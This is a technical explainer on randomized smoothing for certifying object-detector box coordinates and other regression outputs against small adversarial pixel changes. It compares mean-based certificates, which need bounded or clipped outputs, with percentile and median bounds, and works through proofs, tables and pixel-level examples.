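# Percentile and median smoothing for certifying regression outputs and object detection boxes

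## What is certified, and how randomized smoothing works

Median smoothing makes the numerical output of a machine-learning model provably stable. The operator adds different random noise to many copies of one input, runs the model on each copy, and reports the median of the results. Other percentiles of the same results limit how far a small change to the input can move that median. Percentile smoothing is the general form, in which the operator may report another percentile, such as the 10th or 90th. *Detection as Regression* (Chiang, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) proposed the method for object detectors, which find and outline objects in images, and based it on randomized smoothing, an earlier technique for classifiers.

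A certificate for an object detector is a proof that no alteration to the image, up to a stated size, can move a box by more than a stated amount. For example, suppose a detector in a car draws a box around a pedestrian at the kerb. Someone who can alter the image could raise some pixel values and lower others, too slightly for a person to notice, and make the box slide sideways or shrink to the pedestrian's legs. The car would then use the wrong position for the pedestrian.

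### What a detector outputs

For each object, a detector returns a box, a label such as "pedestrian", and a confidence score for whether the box holds an object. The box is defined by four numbers, the horizontal and vertical positions of two opposite corners. Most detectors produce far more boxes than there are objects, then thin them out by non-maximum suppression (NMS). NMS drops every box whose score is below a threshold. It then keeps the highest-scoring remaining box, deletes the boxes that overlap it heavily, and repeats this until every box has been kept or deleted. Some newer detectors, such as the transformer-based DETR, don't use NMS (Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues, 2024). The usual measure of overlap is intersection over union (IoU), the area two boxes share divided by the area they cover together. If a box 100 pixels wide moves 20 pixels sideways, its old and new positions share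 80 columns and together cover 120, so the IoU is 0.67.

An attacker can target any of these outputs. *AdROD* (2026), a paper on defending the detectors of self-driving cars, counts an attack as successful if the detector misses the object, gives it the wrong label, or places its box badly. Most of the mathematics below concerns box placement, since a box is a set of numbers, but a full certificate for a detector must cover all three errors.

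### The attacker and the certificate

The original network is the base model, f, and its input x is a list of pixel values scaled to run from 0 to 1. The attacker replaces x with x + δ. The size of the change is its ℓ2 (Euclidean) norm, ‖δ‖, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each value. The radius ε is the largest size that the certificate covers. As *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) notes, a change of size 1 could alter one pixel by 255 on the usual 0-to-255 brightness scale, a hundred pixels by 25 each, or a thousand by 8 each.

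Changes of that size greatly reduce the accuracy of an undefended detector. Lébé, Prudent and colleagues (2026), in *LipSSD*, attacked a standard detector called SSD on KITTI, a collection of street scenes with cars, cyclists and pedestrians. They measured its mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and is higher when a detector finds more of the real objects and reports fewer false ones. A box counted as correct if its IoU with the true box was at least 0.5. An attack of size 1 aimed at the box positions cut the score from 79.8 to 27.5, and one of size 3 cut it to 7.0. In these 1024 by 1024 pixel images, a change of size 1 spread evenly over all the colour values alters each one by about a seventh of a brightness level.

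In this threat model, the attacker edits the image digitally after the camera has taken it. The attacker may have any knowledge, including the network's weights, and may use any method to search for δ. Physical attacks, such as stickers and projected patterns, need a different threat model. *AdROD* assumes an attacker who cannot alter the image stream and uses visible patterns in the scene. An ℓ2 certificate offers little protection against a sticker, because a patch of 50 by 50 pixels that shifts every colour value by half the available range has an ℓ2 size of about 43, while Chiang and colleagues certified their detectors for ε = 0.36.

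A certificate covers every δ within its radius, whether or not a known attack would produce it. Developers usually judge a defence by running known attacks against it, which cannot rule out that other attacks would succeed. Cohen and colleagues point out that stronger attacks later broke many defences that had passed such tests. The most common defence, adversarial training, adds attacked images to the training set. In object detection it usually depends on one kind of attack, one attack size and one training objective, which, according to Lébé and colleagues, may limit how well it carries over to other attacks.

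A certified output is stable but can still be wrong, so accuracy needs separate evidence. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) make this point in *Position* to criticise how researchers describe certificates. Their example is a classifier that favours the same class with probability 0.75 for every input. Every input gets a certificate, but the answers are useless. A detector that always drew one box in the middle of the frame would also be perfectly stable. A certificate also cannot show whether the image was altered before it arrived, because an altered image can get its own certificate.

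### Smoothing a classifier

It is hard to prove directly that a large network is stable. One family of methods tracks the set of possible inputs through the network layer by layer, which requires particular architectures and a lot of computation. Another limits how much each layer's output can change when its input changes. Lébé and colleagues built their detector this way but offer no certificate for it, citing box regression, NMS and the matching of boxes by IoU as the obstacles. Randomized smoothing instead treats the base model as a black box. Cohen and colleagues' version for classifiers works as follows.

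1. Make n copies of the input x.
2. Add independent Gaussian noise, with standard deviation σ, to every value of every copy.
3. Run the base model on each noisy copy and record the class it returns.
4. Report the class that came up most often.

The smoothed model is the idealised version of this procedure, with infinitely many noisy copies. It returns the class that f is most likely to return under the noise. The noise is much larger than the attacks it guards against. With σ = 0.5, the picture looks heavily grainy, and the grain hides a deliberate change of size 1. The noisy copies of x and the noisy copies of x + δ come from two bell-shaped clouds of points. When ‖δ‖ is small compared with σ, these clouds overlap almost entirely, so f must return each class about as often on one as on the other.

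### How far a probability can move

The certificate comes from putting a number on that overlap. Take any event that either happens or does not when f runs on a noisy input, for example "f answers pedestrian". Suppose the event has probability p when the noise is centred on x. Then its probability when the noise is centred on x + δ lies between

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ) and Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) + ‖δ‖/σ).

Here Φ is the standard normal distribution function, which converts a number of standard deviations into a probability, and Φ⁻¹ does the reverse. The bounds come from converting p into standard deviations, moving down or up by ‖δ‖/σ, and converting back. For p = 0.9 and ‖δ‖/σ = 0.5, Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28, so the bounds are Φ(0.78) ≈ 0.78 and Φ(1.78) ≈ 0.96. An event that happens 90 per cent of the time at x therefore happens between about 78 and 96 per cent of the time at x + δ.

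| Probability at x | Range when ‖δ‖/σ = 0.5 | Range when ‖δ‖/σ = 1 | Range when ‖δ‖/σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.31 to 0.69 | 0.16 to 0.84 | 0.02 to 0.98 |
| 0.90 | 0.78 to 0.96 | 0.61 to 0.99 | 0.24 to above 0.99 |
| 0.99 | 0.97 to above 0.99 | 0.91 to above 0.99 | 0.63 to above 0.99 |

To see where the lower limit comes from, think of the event as a region of input space, the set of all images on which f answers "pedestrian". The region holds a share p of the cloud around x. An adversary who could design the region freely would want it to lose as much of its share as possible when the cloud moves by δ. At any point z, the density of the moved cloud divided by the density of the original one is

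exp( δ·(z − x)/σ² − ‖δ‖²/(2σ²) ),

so the ratio depends only on how far z lies from x in the direction of δ. It is smallest for the points that lie farthest back, against the direction of movement. The adversary therefore fills the region from the back until it holds a share p, and the result is a half-space: everything on one side of a flat boundary at right angles to δ. Seen from x, the boundary stands Φ⁻¹(p) standard deviations along the direction of δ. Seen from x + δ it stands at Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ, and the share behind it is Φ of that number.

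No other region with share p at x has a smaller share at x + δ. If a region with share p differs from the half-space, part of it lies in front of the boundary, and it is missing a part behind the boundary that holds an equal share of the original cloud. Replacing the part in front with the missing part leaves the share at x unchanged but lowers the share at x + δ, because the ratio of the shifted density to the original density is lower behind the boundary. By the same argument, a half-space with share p facing the opposite way gives the upper limit.

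Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers*, derived the same limits using calculus. They took any function with values between 0 and 1, averaged it over the noise, applied Φ⁻¹ to the average, and showed that the result can change by at most ‖δ‖/σ. The half-space also appears in their proof, as the case where the result changes fastest. Their version gives both limits at once and covers graded outputs as well as yes-or-no events.

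The bound depends only on p, σ and ‖δ‖, not on the architecture, the training or the number of pixels. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) treats this as the defining feature of smoothing certificates, because a bound that is a function of the probability alone applies to any classifier without modification. The same feature makes the bound pessimistic, since it must allow for the possibility that f is the half-space, and real networks rarely split the input space along a flat boundary perpendicular to the attack. Cohen and colleagues proved that nobody can improve the bound from p alone; a tighter one needs further knowledge about f. Smoothed classifiers still withstand attacks better than their certificates guarantee, so Delattre, Caillon and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing*, tried to supply some of that knowledge in the form of limits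 on how sharply the base model reacts to its input.

If a classifier's leading class has probability p at x, it keeps its majority as long as the lower limit on its probability stays above one half. This holds whenever ‖δ‖ is below the radius σ·Φ⁻¹(p), which is 0.32 for p = 0.9 and σ = 0.25.

### Which model has the guarantee, and how sure it is

The guarantee applies only to the smoothed model. The base model stays as fragile as before, so an operator who deploys it instead gets no protection from the certificate. Smoothing also reduces accuracy, since the base model must now work on noisy images. On ImageNet, a standard test with a thousand classes, Cohen and colleagues measured 67 per cent accuracy for their smoothed classifier at σ = 0.25 and 44 per cent at σ = 1. The classifier was both correct and certified at radius 0.5 on 49 per cent of the images at σ = 0.25, and at radius 3 on 12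 per cent at σ = 1. Salman and colleagues raised the 49 per cent to 56 by training the base model on attacks against the smoothed model, without changing the certification procedure.

The guarantee also comes with a confidence level, because nobody can compute p exactly for a neural network. Cohen and colleagues used 100 noisy copies to guess the leading class and then 100,000 fresh ones to estimate its probability. From the second count they calculated a lower limit on p that holds with 99.9 per cent confidence, and used it in the radius formula. If the limit was one half or below, the procedure abstained. Certifying one ImageNet image took 110 seconds. The remaining 0.1 per cent is the chance that an unlucky draw of noise produces too large a radius. It does not depend on the attacker's skill, since no attack within the radius can change the smoothed classifier's prediction if the estimate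 is sound. However, the attacker must not know the noise in advance, because the calculation assumes that the draws are independent of the input, and someone who could predict them could fit δ to them.

### Numbers have no majority

Step 4 of the procedure fails when the output is a number. Suppose three noisy runs place the left edge of the pedestrian's box at 412.31, 411.87 and 413.02. With enough decimal places, no value ever repeats, so there is nothing to count. Rounding to whole pixels would make it possible to count votes, but they would spread over a dozen neighbouring values. The gap between the winner and the runner-up would then be close to zero, and the certified radius depends on that gap. Such a vote would also treat a one-pixel error the same as a 300-pixel error, although users of the box care mainly about the size of the error.

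The obvious replacement for the vote is the average of the runs, but its certificate requires outputs with known limits, and a few extreme runs can shift the average a lot. The probability bound applies unchanged to numerical outputs because it holds for any event, including "the left edge lies to the left of pixel 410". Median smoothing uses events of this kind.

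## Smoothing with the mean, and why it needs bounded or clipped outputs

Mean smoothing follows the same steps as the smoothed classifier, but reports the average of the noisy runs instead of the most common answer. With infinitely many copies, the smoothed model is

g(x) = E[f(x + noise)],

where E stands for the average over the noise. Its certificate comes from rescaling the outputs so that the limits on a probability apply to them.

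### Rescaling the outputs

Suppose f never returns a number below l or above u. Subtract l from every output and divide by u − l. The rescaled outputs run from 0 to 1, and their average is q = (g(x) − l)/(u − l). The limits on a probability also hold for such an average, as Salman and colleagues showed. An attack of size ε or less therefore keeps the rescaled average between Φ(Φ⁻¹(q) − ε/σ) and Φ(Φ⁻¹(q) + ε/σ). Undoing the rescaling gives the certificate:

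l + (u − l)·Φ(Φ⁻¹(q) − ε/σ) ≤ g(x + δ) ≤ l + (u − l)·Φ(Φ⁻¹(q) + ε/σ).

Chiang and colleagues derived the bound this way, and *Fortifying Time Series* (2026), a paper on certified anomaly detection, gives the same bound. Like the bound on a probability, it holds for almost any base model. According to the survey *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), f only has to be measurable, a technical condition that any practical network meets.

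The worst-case f is again defined by a half-space. It returns u inside the half-space and l outside it, as *Certifying Confidence via Randomized Smoothing* (Kumar, Levine and colleagues, 2020) describes for this certificate. This f reaches the limits exactly, so g(x), l and u alone cannot give tighter ones.

### Why an unlimited output has no certificate

If u is infinite, the rescaling is impossible, and no other argument from the mean alone can replace it, because an attack can make a very rare event many times more likely. With σ = 0.25 and ε = 0.36, the values in Chiang and colleagues' experiments, ε/σ is 1.44, and an event with a probability of one in a hundred at x can become 19 times as likely under attack. The factor is about 460 for an event with a probability of one in a million, and about 2,600 for one in a billion.

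Suppose f returns 208 on nearly every noisy copy, but adds 10 million to its answer in a region that holds one millionth of the noise cloud. The mean at x is 218, but an attack that moves the cloud towards this region can raise it to about 4,800. If the region is a thousand times smaller and the extra amount a thousand times larger, the mean at x is still 218, but the attack can raise it to about 26,000. Repeating this change can make the shift arbitrarily large. The operator would probably notice nothing beforehand, since 2,000 noisy runs have only a 1 in 500 chance of including any output from the one-millionth region.

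A bound on only one side isn't enough. A predicted distance, for example, can't be negative but may have no maximum. As u grows while l and g(x) stay fixed, the certificate's upper limit goes to infinity and its lower limit falls to l, which was already known. The outputs must be bounded even if extreme values are rare. In an example from Chiang and colleagues, the outputs under noise follow the standard normal distribution. Almost all of them lie between −4 and 4, but the formula gives no limit because the distribution is unbounded. *Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression* (Zhang and Frank, 2026) shows that another constraint on the outputs, such as a limit on their variance, can replace the range.

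### A box edge in a 416-pixel image

Box coordinates are bounded because a box must lie inside the image. In an image 416 pixels wide, the left edge is between l = 0 and u = 416. The certificate for σ = 0.25 and ε = 0.36 depends on the mean as follows.

| Mean position of the edge | Certified interval | Width of the interval |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.4 to 171 | 171 |
| 104 | 7 to 324 | 316 |
| 208 | 31 to 385 | 354 |
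| 396 | 245 to 415.6 | 171 |

For the edge in the middle, q is 0.5 and Φ⁻¹(q) is 0, so the limits are 416·Φ(−1.44) ≈ 31 and 416·Φ(1.44) ≈ 385. The edge must already lie between 0 and 416, so the certificate rules out only 15 per cent of the possible positions.

*CROP* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2021), a paper on certifying reinforcement learning, gives a simpler bound that grows linearly with the size of the attack. Under it, the mean moves by at most √(2/π)·(u − l)·ε/σ. Here the bound is 478 pixels, which is more than the width of the image, so it rules out nothing.

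The table shows the weakness that Chiang and colleagues call location dependence. The interval is widest when the mean is halfway between l and u, and narrows towards either end. A pedestrian in the centre of the picture therefore gets a weaker certificate than the same pedestrian near the border, even if the detector handles both equally well. This is the opposite of what a car needs, because the people straight ahead matter most.

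The certificate also does not depend on how closely the outputs agree. One detector might put the edge between 207 and 209 under any noise, while another puts it at 0 half the time and at 416 the other half. If both have a mean of 208, both get the interval from 31 to 385. No attack could move the first detector's mean outside 207 to 209, but the second's could move as far as the certificate allows. Kumar and colleagues make the same point with a classifier that gives its leading class a score of 0.55 on every noisy copy. No attack can change its average score, but the mean certificate must also cover a classifier that scores 1 on 55 per cent of the noisy copies and 0 on the rest. At σ = 0.25, the certificate therefore guarantees an average above one half only up to a radius of 0.03.

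Kumar and colleagues fixed this by using the whole distribution of the outputs. They estimate how often the output exceeds each of a series of thresholds, apply the probability bound to each estimate, and combine the results into limits on the mean. Suppose one run in a thousand puts the edge to the left of 203 and one in a thousand puts it to the right of 213. Under attack, each share can rise to about 5 per cent. At worst, 95 per cent of the runs stay at 203 and the rest drop to 0, which gives a lower limit of 193. The same calculation on the other side gives an upper limit of 223. On ImageNet and on CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten classes, this method certified clearly more images than the plain mean certificate did. But it still needs l and u, because the few runs beyond the last threshold could lie anywhere up to the end of the range.

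Chiang and colleagues' remaining objection is that averaging blurs the prediction, because the average can be a value that f never returns. If half of the noisy runs outline a pedestrian on the left pavement and half outline one on the right, the average box lies in the empty road between them. The problem is worse for labels, which Chiang and colleagues treat as one more number in the output. If 1 stands for a car, 2 for a pedestrian and 3 for a bicycle, a detector that returns "car" in half of the runs and "bicycle" in the other half has an average label of "pedestrian".

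A wider range also increases the sampling error. Kumar and colleagues use Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on how far a sample average can be from the true average. For n runs and confidence level c, the margin is (u − l)·√(ln(1/(1 − c))/(2n)). With 2,000 runs and 99.9 per cent confidence, the margin is 17 pixels on each side for a range of 416. This widens the interval for the central edge to about 25 to 391.

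### Clipping and its price

If the range is infinite or too wide, the operator can narrow it by clipping, which replaces any output below l with l and any output above u with u before taking the average. The clipped model is itself a base model, so the certificate applies to it without changes. For example, if the operator clips the edge to the range from 158 to 258 and the mean of the clipped outputs is 208, the interval shrinks from 31–385 to 165.5–250.5.

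Most of this improvement comes from clipping. Clipping alone guarantees that the edge stays between 158 and 258 under an attack of any size, and smoothing narrows that 100-pixel range by only 15 pixels. When the mean is in the middle of the range, the certified interval covers a fraction 2Φ(ε/σ) − 1 of the range, whatever its width. Here that fraction is 0.85, so to certify the central edge to within 10 pixels either way, the operator would have to clip it to a range less than 24 pixels wide.

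However, a clipped model can't output values outside the range. If the true edge is at 300, the clipped detector places it at 258 at best, and more sampling can't remove this error of 42 pixels. The certificate doesn't reveal the error either. If every noisy run puts the edge at 300, all the clipped outputs equal 258, q is 1, and the certified interval shrinks to the single point 258. Clipping can also distort estimates inside the range, because it pulls outputs that overshoot the nearer bound back to that bound, which shifts the average towards the middle.

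The operator must fix the clipping range before the input arrives, because an attacker can move a range that is computed from the input. Suppose the operator runs the detector once on the incoming image and clips to 50 pixels on either side of the edge it finds, so that the range follows the object to any position. An attacker who moves this first detection from 208 to 358 also moves the range from 158–258 to 308–408, and the smoothed edge must then lie in the new range. The proof also fails, because it compares the averages of a single function f over two overlapping clouds, whereas a range computed from the input gives one clipped function at x and another at x + δ.

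In practice, researchers have taken the range from earlier data. Wu and colleagues use a Q-network, which scores each available action by the total reward an agent can expect after taking it. These scores have no natural limits, so Wu and colleagues run the network on many valid states, estimate the lowest and highest scores, and clip to those values when certifying. Their certificate guarantees that the agent's chosen action stays the same, and a wide range also weakens this guarantee. If the best two actions have average scores of 10 and 8 and the range is 0 to 20, the certified radius is 0.127σ. With a range of −90 to 110, it falls to 0.0125σ, about a tenth as much.

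Bahari, Saadatnejad and colleagues (2024), in *Certified Human Trajectory Prediction*, did much the same for a model that predicts where pedestrians will walk. They ran it on all the training data, recorded the smallest and largest value of each predicted coordinate, and clipped later predictions to that range. They call this "adaptive clamping", although the range does not adapt to new inputs. Both papers need the clipping because a new input could produce an output outside the range seen on old data. Even with clipping, they found that the mean gave considerably wider certified bounds than the median, which needs no clipping, though an operator can combine the two.

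### Where the mean is still reasonable

Some outputs naturally have a short range. Kumar and colleagues certify confidence scores, which run from 0 to 1. Zhang and Frank certify the angle of a rotated digit, from −180 to 180 degrees, and a person's age estimated from a photograph, from 0 to 116 years.

Whether such a range is short enough depends on the output tolerance T, the largest change the user accepts. For a mean in the middle of the range, the certificate guarantees a change of at most T up to a radius of σ·Φ⁻¹(1/2 + T/(u − l)). The tolerances for angle and age in the table are Zhang and Frank's, and the other two are illustrations.

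| Output | Range | Tolerance T | Certified radius at σ = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence score | 0 to 1 | 0.1 | 0.063 |
| Age in years | 0 to 116 | 6 | 0.033 |
| Box edge in pixels | 0 to 416 | 20 | 0.030 |
| Angle in degrees | −180 to 180 | 10 | 0.017 |

All four radii are far below 0.36. The confidence score has the largest radius because its tolerance is a tenth of its range, whereas the angle's tolerance is only a thirty-sixth of its range.

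Smoothing with the mean gives a much tighter guarantee when the mean output is close to one end of its range. At ε/σ = 1.44, an average confidence score of 0.5 could fall to 0.07, but one of 0.99 can't fall below 0.81, and one of 0.999 can't fall below 0.95. A detector that is nearly certain of an object can therefore get a useful guarantee on its average score. But closeness is relative to the whole range, so a box edge with a mean position only 2 pixels from the left border of the 416-pixel image could still move to pixel 52.

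## Smoothing with the median: the percentile bound and its proof

Median smoothing reports the median of the model's outputs on noisy copies of the input. A few extreme outputs barely change the median, so its certificate, like that for any other percentile, doesn't require the outputs to be bounded.

### Two forms of a percentile

The p-th percentile should be the value y such that the noisy outputs are at or below y with probability p. Sometimes no such value exists. If f returns 0 for every input, the probability of an output at or below y is 0 for every negative y and 1 for every other y, so it never equals 50 per cent. Chiang and colleagues therefore use inequalities, which give two forms of the percentile:

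lower form: h_p(x) = sup{ y : P[f(x + noise) ≤ y] ≤ p }

upper form: h_p(x) = inf{ y : P[f(x + noise) ≤ y] ≥ p }

The supremum (sup) of a set is the smallest number that no member exceeds, and the infimum (inf) is the largest number that no member falls below. The draft that Chiang and colleagues submitted to NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, used a maximum instead of a supremum in the first formula. A reviewer objected that a constant function would then have no median. If the function always equals 0, the inequality holds for every negative y, and there is no largest negative number. The supremum of these values is 0, and the upper form also gives 0.

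The two forms differ only when the outputs have a gap exactly at level p. If half of the noisy runs put a box edge at pixel 208 and the other half at 308, the probability of an output at or below y is 50 per cent for every y from 208 up to, but not including, 308. The upper form gives 208 as the median and the lower form gives 308. The lower form gives the larger number here, but it is called "lower" because it sets the lower end of the certificate.

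### The bound

The certificate uses two other percentiles of the same outputs. For a radius ε and a noise level σ, their levels are

lower level = Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ε/σ) and upper level = Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) + ε/σ).

Chiang and colleagues' lemma bounds h_p(x + δ) for every δ with ‖δ‖ < ε. The lower bound is the lower form of the percentile of f(x + noise) at the lower level, and the upper bound is the upper form at the upper level. Both bounds depend only on noisy copies of x, so the operator doesn't have to search for attacks or run the model on an attacked image. For the median, Φ⁻¹(p) is 0, so the two levels are Φ(−ε/σ) and Φ(ε/σ).

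### The proof

The proof reduces the question about numbers to one about the probability of a single event, so the bound on probabilities applies. The argument for the upper limit is as follows.

1. Fix a threshold. Let U be the percentile of f(x + noise) at the upper level. U depends on x but not on δ.
2. Take the event "the output is at or below U". By the definition of U, its probability at x is at least the upper level.
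3. Apply the probability bound. At x + δ, the probability of this event is at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(upper level) − ‖δ‖/σ). Since Φ⁻¹(upper level) = Φ⁻¹(p) + ε/σ, this equals Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) + (ε − ‖δ‖)/σ), which is greater than p.
4. Convert back to a percentile. More than a share p of the outputs at x + δ are at or below U, so their p-th percentile can't be above U.

The proof of the lower limit works the same way. Let L be the percentile at the lower level, and take any y below L. The probability that the output is at or below y is at most the lower level at x, so it is less than p at x + δ. Since this holds for every y below L, the p-th percentile at x + δ is at least L.

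In step 3, Chiang and colleagues apply Salman and colleagues' result for functions with values between 0 and 1 to the function that equals 1 when the output is at or below the threshold and 0 otherwise. This function stays between 0 and 1 whatever the range of f, so the limits l and u of the mean certificate do not appear.

Chiang and colleagues' proof treats the probability in step 2 as equal to the upper level. When outputs are discrete, many can share the value U, and the probability can then be higher, but this only strengthens the conclusion. The strict inequality ‖δ‖ < ε also matters for discrete outputs. It makes the probability in step 3 strictly greater than p, so the limits hold for both forms of the percentile at x + δ. If ‖δ‖ equaled ε, the probability could equal p, and the two forms could fall on opposite sides of a gap between output values.

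### A box edge under the percentile bound

At σ = 0.25 and ε = 0.36, ε/σ is again 1.44. Since Φ(−1.44) ≈ 0.075 and Φ(1.44) ≈ 0.925, the median under attack lies between the 7.5th and 92.5th percentiles of the outputs at x. If the edge's position across noisy runs is normally distributed around pixel 208 with a standard deviation of 3 pixels, these percentiles are 1.44 standard deviations, or 4.3 pixels, from the median, so the certified interval runs from 203.7 to 212.3. For the same edge, the certified interval for the mean runs from 31 to 385.

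| Radius ε at σ = 0.25 | Percentiles that limit the median | Interval if the outputs are normal with standard deviation 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 34.5th and 65.5th | ±1.2 pixels |
| 0.25 | 15.9th and 84.1st | ±3.0 pixels |
| 0.36 | 7.5th and 92.5th | ±4.3 pixels |
| 0.50 | 2.3rd and 97.7th | ±6.0 pixels |

With finitely many runs, the operator must estimate these percentiles, which widens the interval somewhat.

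For normal outputs with standard deviation s, the interval is ±s·ε/σ around any percentile. An operator who prefers to overestimate could report the 90th percentile, which under attack stays between the 43.7th and 99.7th percentiles at x. That interval is also ±4.3 pixels, but its upper bound is in the extreme tail, where the operator has few samples and real outputs may be far from normal.

The width of the interval now depends on how closely the noisy outputs agree. If a detector puts the edge between 207 and 209 on every run, the median's interval is at most 2 pixels wide, and it would be equally narrow anywhere else in the image. Rare extreme outputs also no longer widen the interval. In the earlier example, where f adds 10 million to its answer on one millionth of the noise, the 7.5th and 92.5th percentiles are both 208, so no attack within the radius can move the median.

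The mean is sometimes the better choice. If a detector puts the edge at 0 in half of the runs and at 416 in the other half, the percentile bound allows the full range from 0 to 416, while the mean certificate gives 31 to 385. The mean bound is tighter because the mean changes gradually as runs move from one value to the other, while the median jumps as soon as the majority changes.

### When the outputs form two clusters

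A detector's outputs under noise may form two clusters, for example because it sometimes mistakes a pedestrian's shadow for part of the body. Suppose most noisy runs put the right edge of the box near pixel 208 and a minority put it near 308, each cluster with a normal spread of 3 pixels. With ε/σ = 1.44, the certificate depends on the size of the minority as follows.

| Share of runs near 308 | Median | Certified interval |
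|---|---|---|
| 0% | 208.0 | 203.7 to 212.3 |
| 5% | 208.2 | 203.8 to 213.8 |
| 7% | 208.3 | 203.8 to 215.7 |
| 8% | 208.3 | 203.8 to 303.4 |
| 10% | 208.4 | 203.8 to 306.0 |

As the minority's share of the runs rises from 7 to 8 per cent, the interval grows from 12 pixels to almost 100, while the median barely changes. The 92.5th percentile moves from the main cluster to the minority cluster when that share passes 7.5 per cent. An attack within the radius can raise an event's probability from 7.5 per cent at x to as much as 50 per cent at x + δ, so 7.5 per cent is also the largest share that such an attack can't turn into a majority.

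If a minority cluster holds a share m of the outputs, the interval stays in the main cluster up to a radius of σ·Φ⁻¹(1 − m). With m = 10 per cent and σ = 0.25, this radius is 0.32, the same as for a smoothed classifier whose leading class has a probability of 0.9. In effect, the median certificate selects the main cluster, as a majority vote would, and then bounds how far the output can move within it.

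Once the interval spans the gap, it includes many positions that the median can't take. For example, the interval from 203.8 to 306.0 includes pixel 250, but the median can't be there because no run puts the edge near it. Chiang and colleagues consider it an advantage that a percentile, unlike an average, is always a value that f can return, so the median selects one of two candidate boxes. With three or more candidate boxes, each coordinate's median is still a value that f can return, but the medians may come from different boxes. If a third of the runs return left and right edges of 10 and 90, a third return 20 and 50, and a third return 30 and 70, the medians are 20 and 70, which no run returned together.

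Labels have a related problem, because the median depends on how the operator numbers them. If the runs split 45, 10 and 45 per cent between car (1), pedestrian (2) and bicycle (3), the median label is "pedestrian", the least common answer. The problem is at least visible in the certificate in this case, because at ε/σ = 1.44 the lower limit is "car" and the upper limit is "bicycle", so the label has no guarantee.

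Sometimes both clusters are correct and the user needs to know about each. Figueiredo, Mathiesen and colleagues (2026), in *Clustered Randomized Smoothing for Stochastic Prediction Functions*, give the example of a car approaching a junction where an oncoming vehicle may turn across its path at once or wait for it to pass. A single smoothed path can't represent both possibilities. They divide the noisy predictions into clusters, smooth each cluster separately, and draw one of the smoothed values at random, weighted by each cluster's share of the runs. Their proof applies the same shift by ε/σ to the probability of each cluster. At ε/σ = 1.44, a cluster with 10 per cent of the runs could have between 0.3 and 56 per cent under attack, so the clusters' probabilities can remain very uncertain even when their positions are well certified.

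### Infinite outputs and clipping

The certificate is finite as long as the two outer percentiles are finite. Suppose a model estimates the distance to whatever a pixel shows and returns infinity for the sky. The upper limit, the 92.5th percentile, is finite if 5 per cent of the noisy runs return infinity, but infinite if 10 per cent do. The median and the lower limit are finite in both cases. Object detectors have the same problem when a box is missing from some runs.

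An operator who knows a sensible range can still use it, and clipping costs less here than it does with the mean. Clipping may merge values, but it never reverses their order. The operator can therefore clip every output and then take the percentile, or take the percentile first and clip that one number, with the same result:

h_p(clip(f)) = clip(h_p(f)).

As with the mean, the operator must fix a range in advance, and clipping moves any value outside it to the nearer end. In the case above, where 10 per cent of the runs are near 308, clipping to the range from 158 to 258 moves those outputs to 258. They are still above the median, so the median stays at 208.4, while the interval shrinks from 203.8–306.0 to 203.8–258. Clipping caps the interval without shifting a median that is already inside the range, whereas the average of the same runs would fall from 218 to 213.

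The same rule holds for every continuous function that preserves order, such as a change of units or a logarithm. If a model predicts the logarithm of a distance, the operator can certify the median logarithm and convert the median and both limits to metres. This doesn't work for the mean, because the average of the logarithms is not the logarithm of the average.

In *Variational Randomized Smoothing for Sample-Wise Adversarial Robustness*, Hase, Wang and colleagues (2024) built a smoothed image classifier in which a second network, the selector, chooses the noise level for each image. An attacker could push the selector towards a harmful noise level, so they smoothed its output too. They used the median and the percentile bound because the output has no maximum, which rules out the mean certificate. The certified limits could still be wide, and on average over the CIFAR-10 test images, they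 moved further from the median as the permitted attack grew. Hase and colleagues therefore also clipped the output, for example to between 0.68 and 1.10 when the training noise was 1.00.

Clipping reduced the loss of certified accuracy under larger attacks on the selector. But these certified results are approximate, because Hase and colleagues checked only the selector's two noise limits and the median. A full guarantee would have to cover every noise level between the limits.

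### Where the bound is exact, and what it misses

For a linear function, the percentile bound equals the true worst case. Let f(x) = w·x + b, a weighted sum of the pixel values plus a constant. Under noise, its outputs are normally distributed with mean f(x) and standard deviation σ‖w‖, so the median is f(x) and smoothing leaves the function unchanged. The certified interval is f(x) ± σ‖w‖·ε/σ. The noise level σ cancels, leaving f(x) ± ‖w‖ε, so more noise would not improve the certificate. An attack of size ε in the direction of w moves the output by exactly ‖w‖ε. Cohen and colleagues proved that for linear classifiers with two classes, the certified radius likewise equals the true distance to the boundary.

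The bound is also exact for any continuous function of w·x that never decreases, because such a function preserves order. Functions of this kind show that nobody can improve the lemma from the noisy outputs at x alone. Whatever distribution those outputs have, let Q(t) be its percentile at level t, choose a direction u of length 1, and define

f(z) = Q(Φ(u·(z − x)/σ)).

When noise is added to x, this function's outputs have exactly the observed distribution. Moving the input by ε along u shifts the percentile at level p to the percentile at the upper level, and moving the input by ε in the opposite direction shifts it to the percentile at the lower level. An operator who has seen only the noisy outputs can't rule out that the base model is this function.

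Cohen and colleagues distinguish this sense of a tight bound, in which some base model reaches the limit, from a stronger one, in which the given model reaches it. Most models don't. Suppose a detector's box edge depends on a single pixel value x₁ as 208 + 4.24·sin(100·x₁). With σ = 0.25, the noise spans several cycles of the sine. The outputs have a standard deviation of 3 pixels, like the normal outputs above, and the percentile bound gives about 203.9 to 212.1. But the median is almost exactly 208 for every x₁, so an attacker can't move it. The median of a linear function with the same spread would move by the full 4.3 pixels. The percentiles measure how much the output varies under noise, but not whether an attacker can use that variation to shift the median.

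Cohen and colleagues give a more extreme example, a classifier whose input is a single number. It returns −1 when the input is between −0.61 and 0.61, and 1 otherwise. With σ = 1, 54 per cent of the noisy outputs at input 0 are 1. This share is higher at every other input, because less of the noise falls inside the central interval, so the smoothed output is 1 everywhere. The certificate at 0 nevertheless covers a radius of only 0.1, and a slightly wider central interval brings that radius as close to zero as desired. The median of these outputs has the same certificate.

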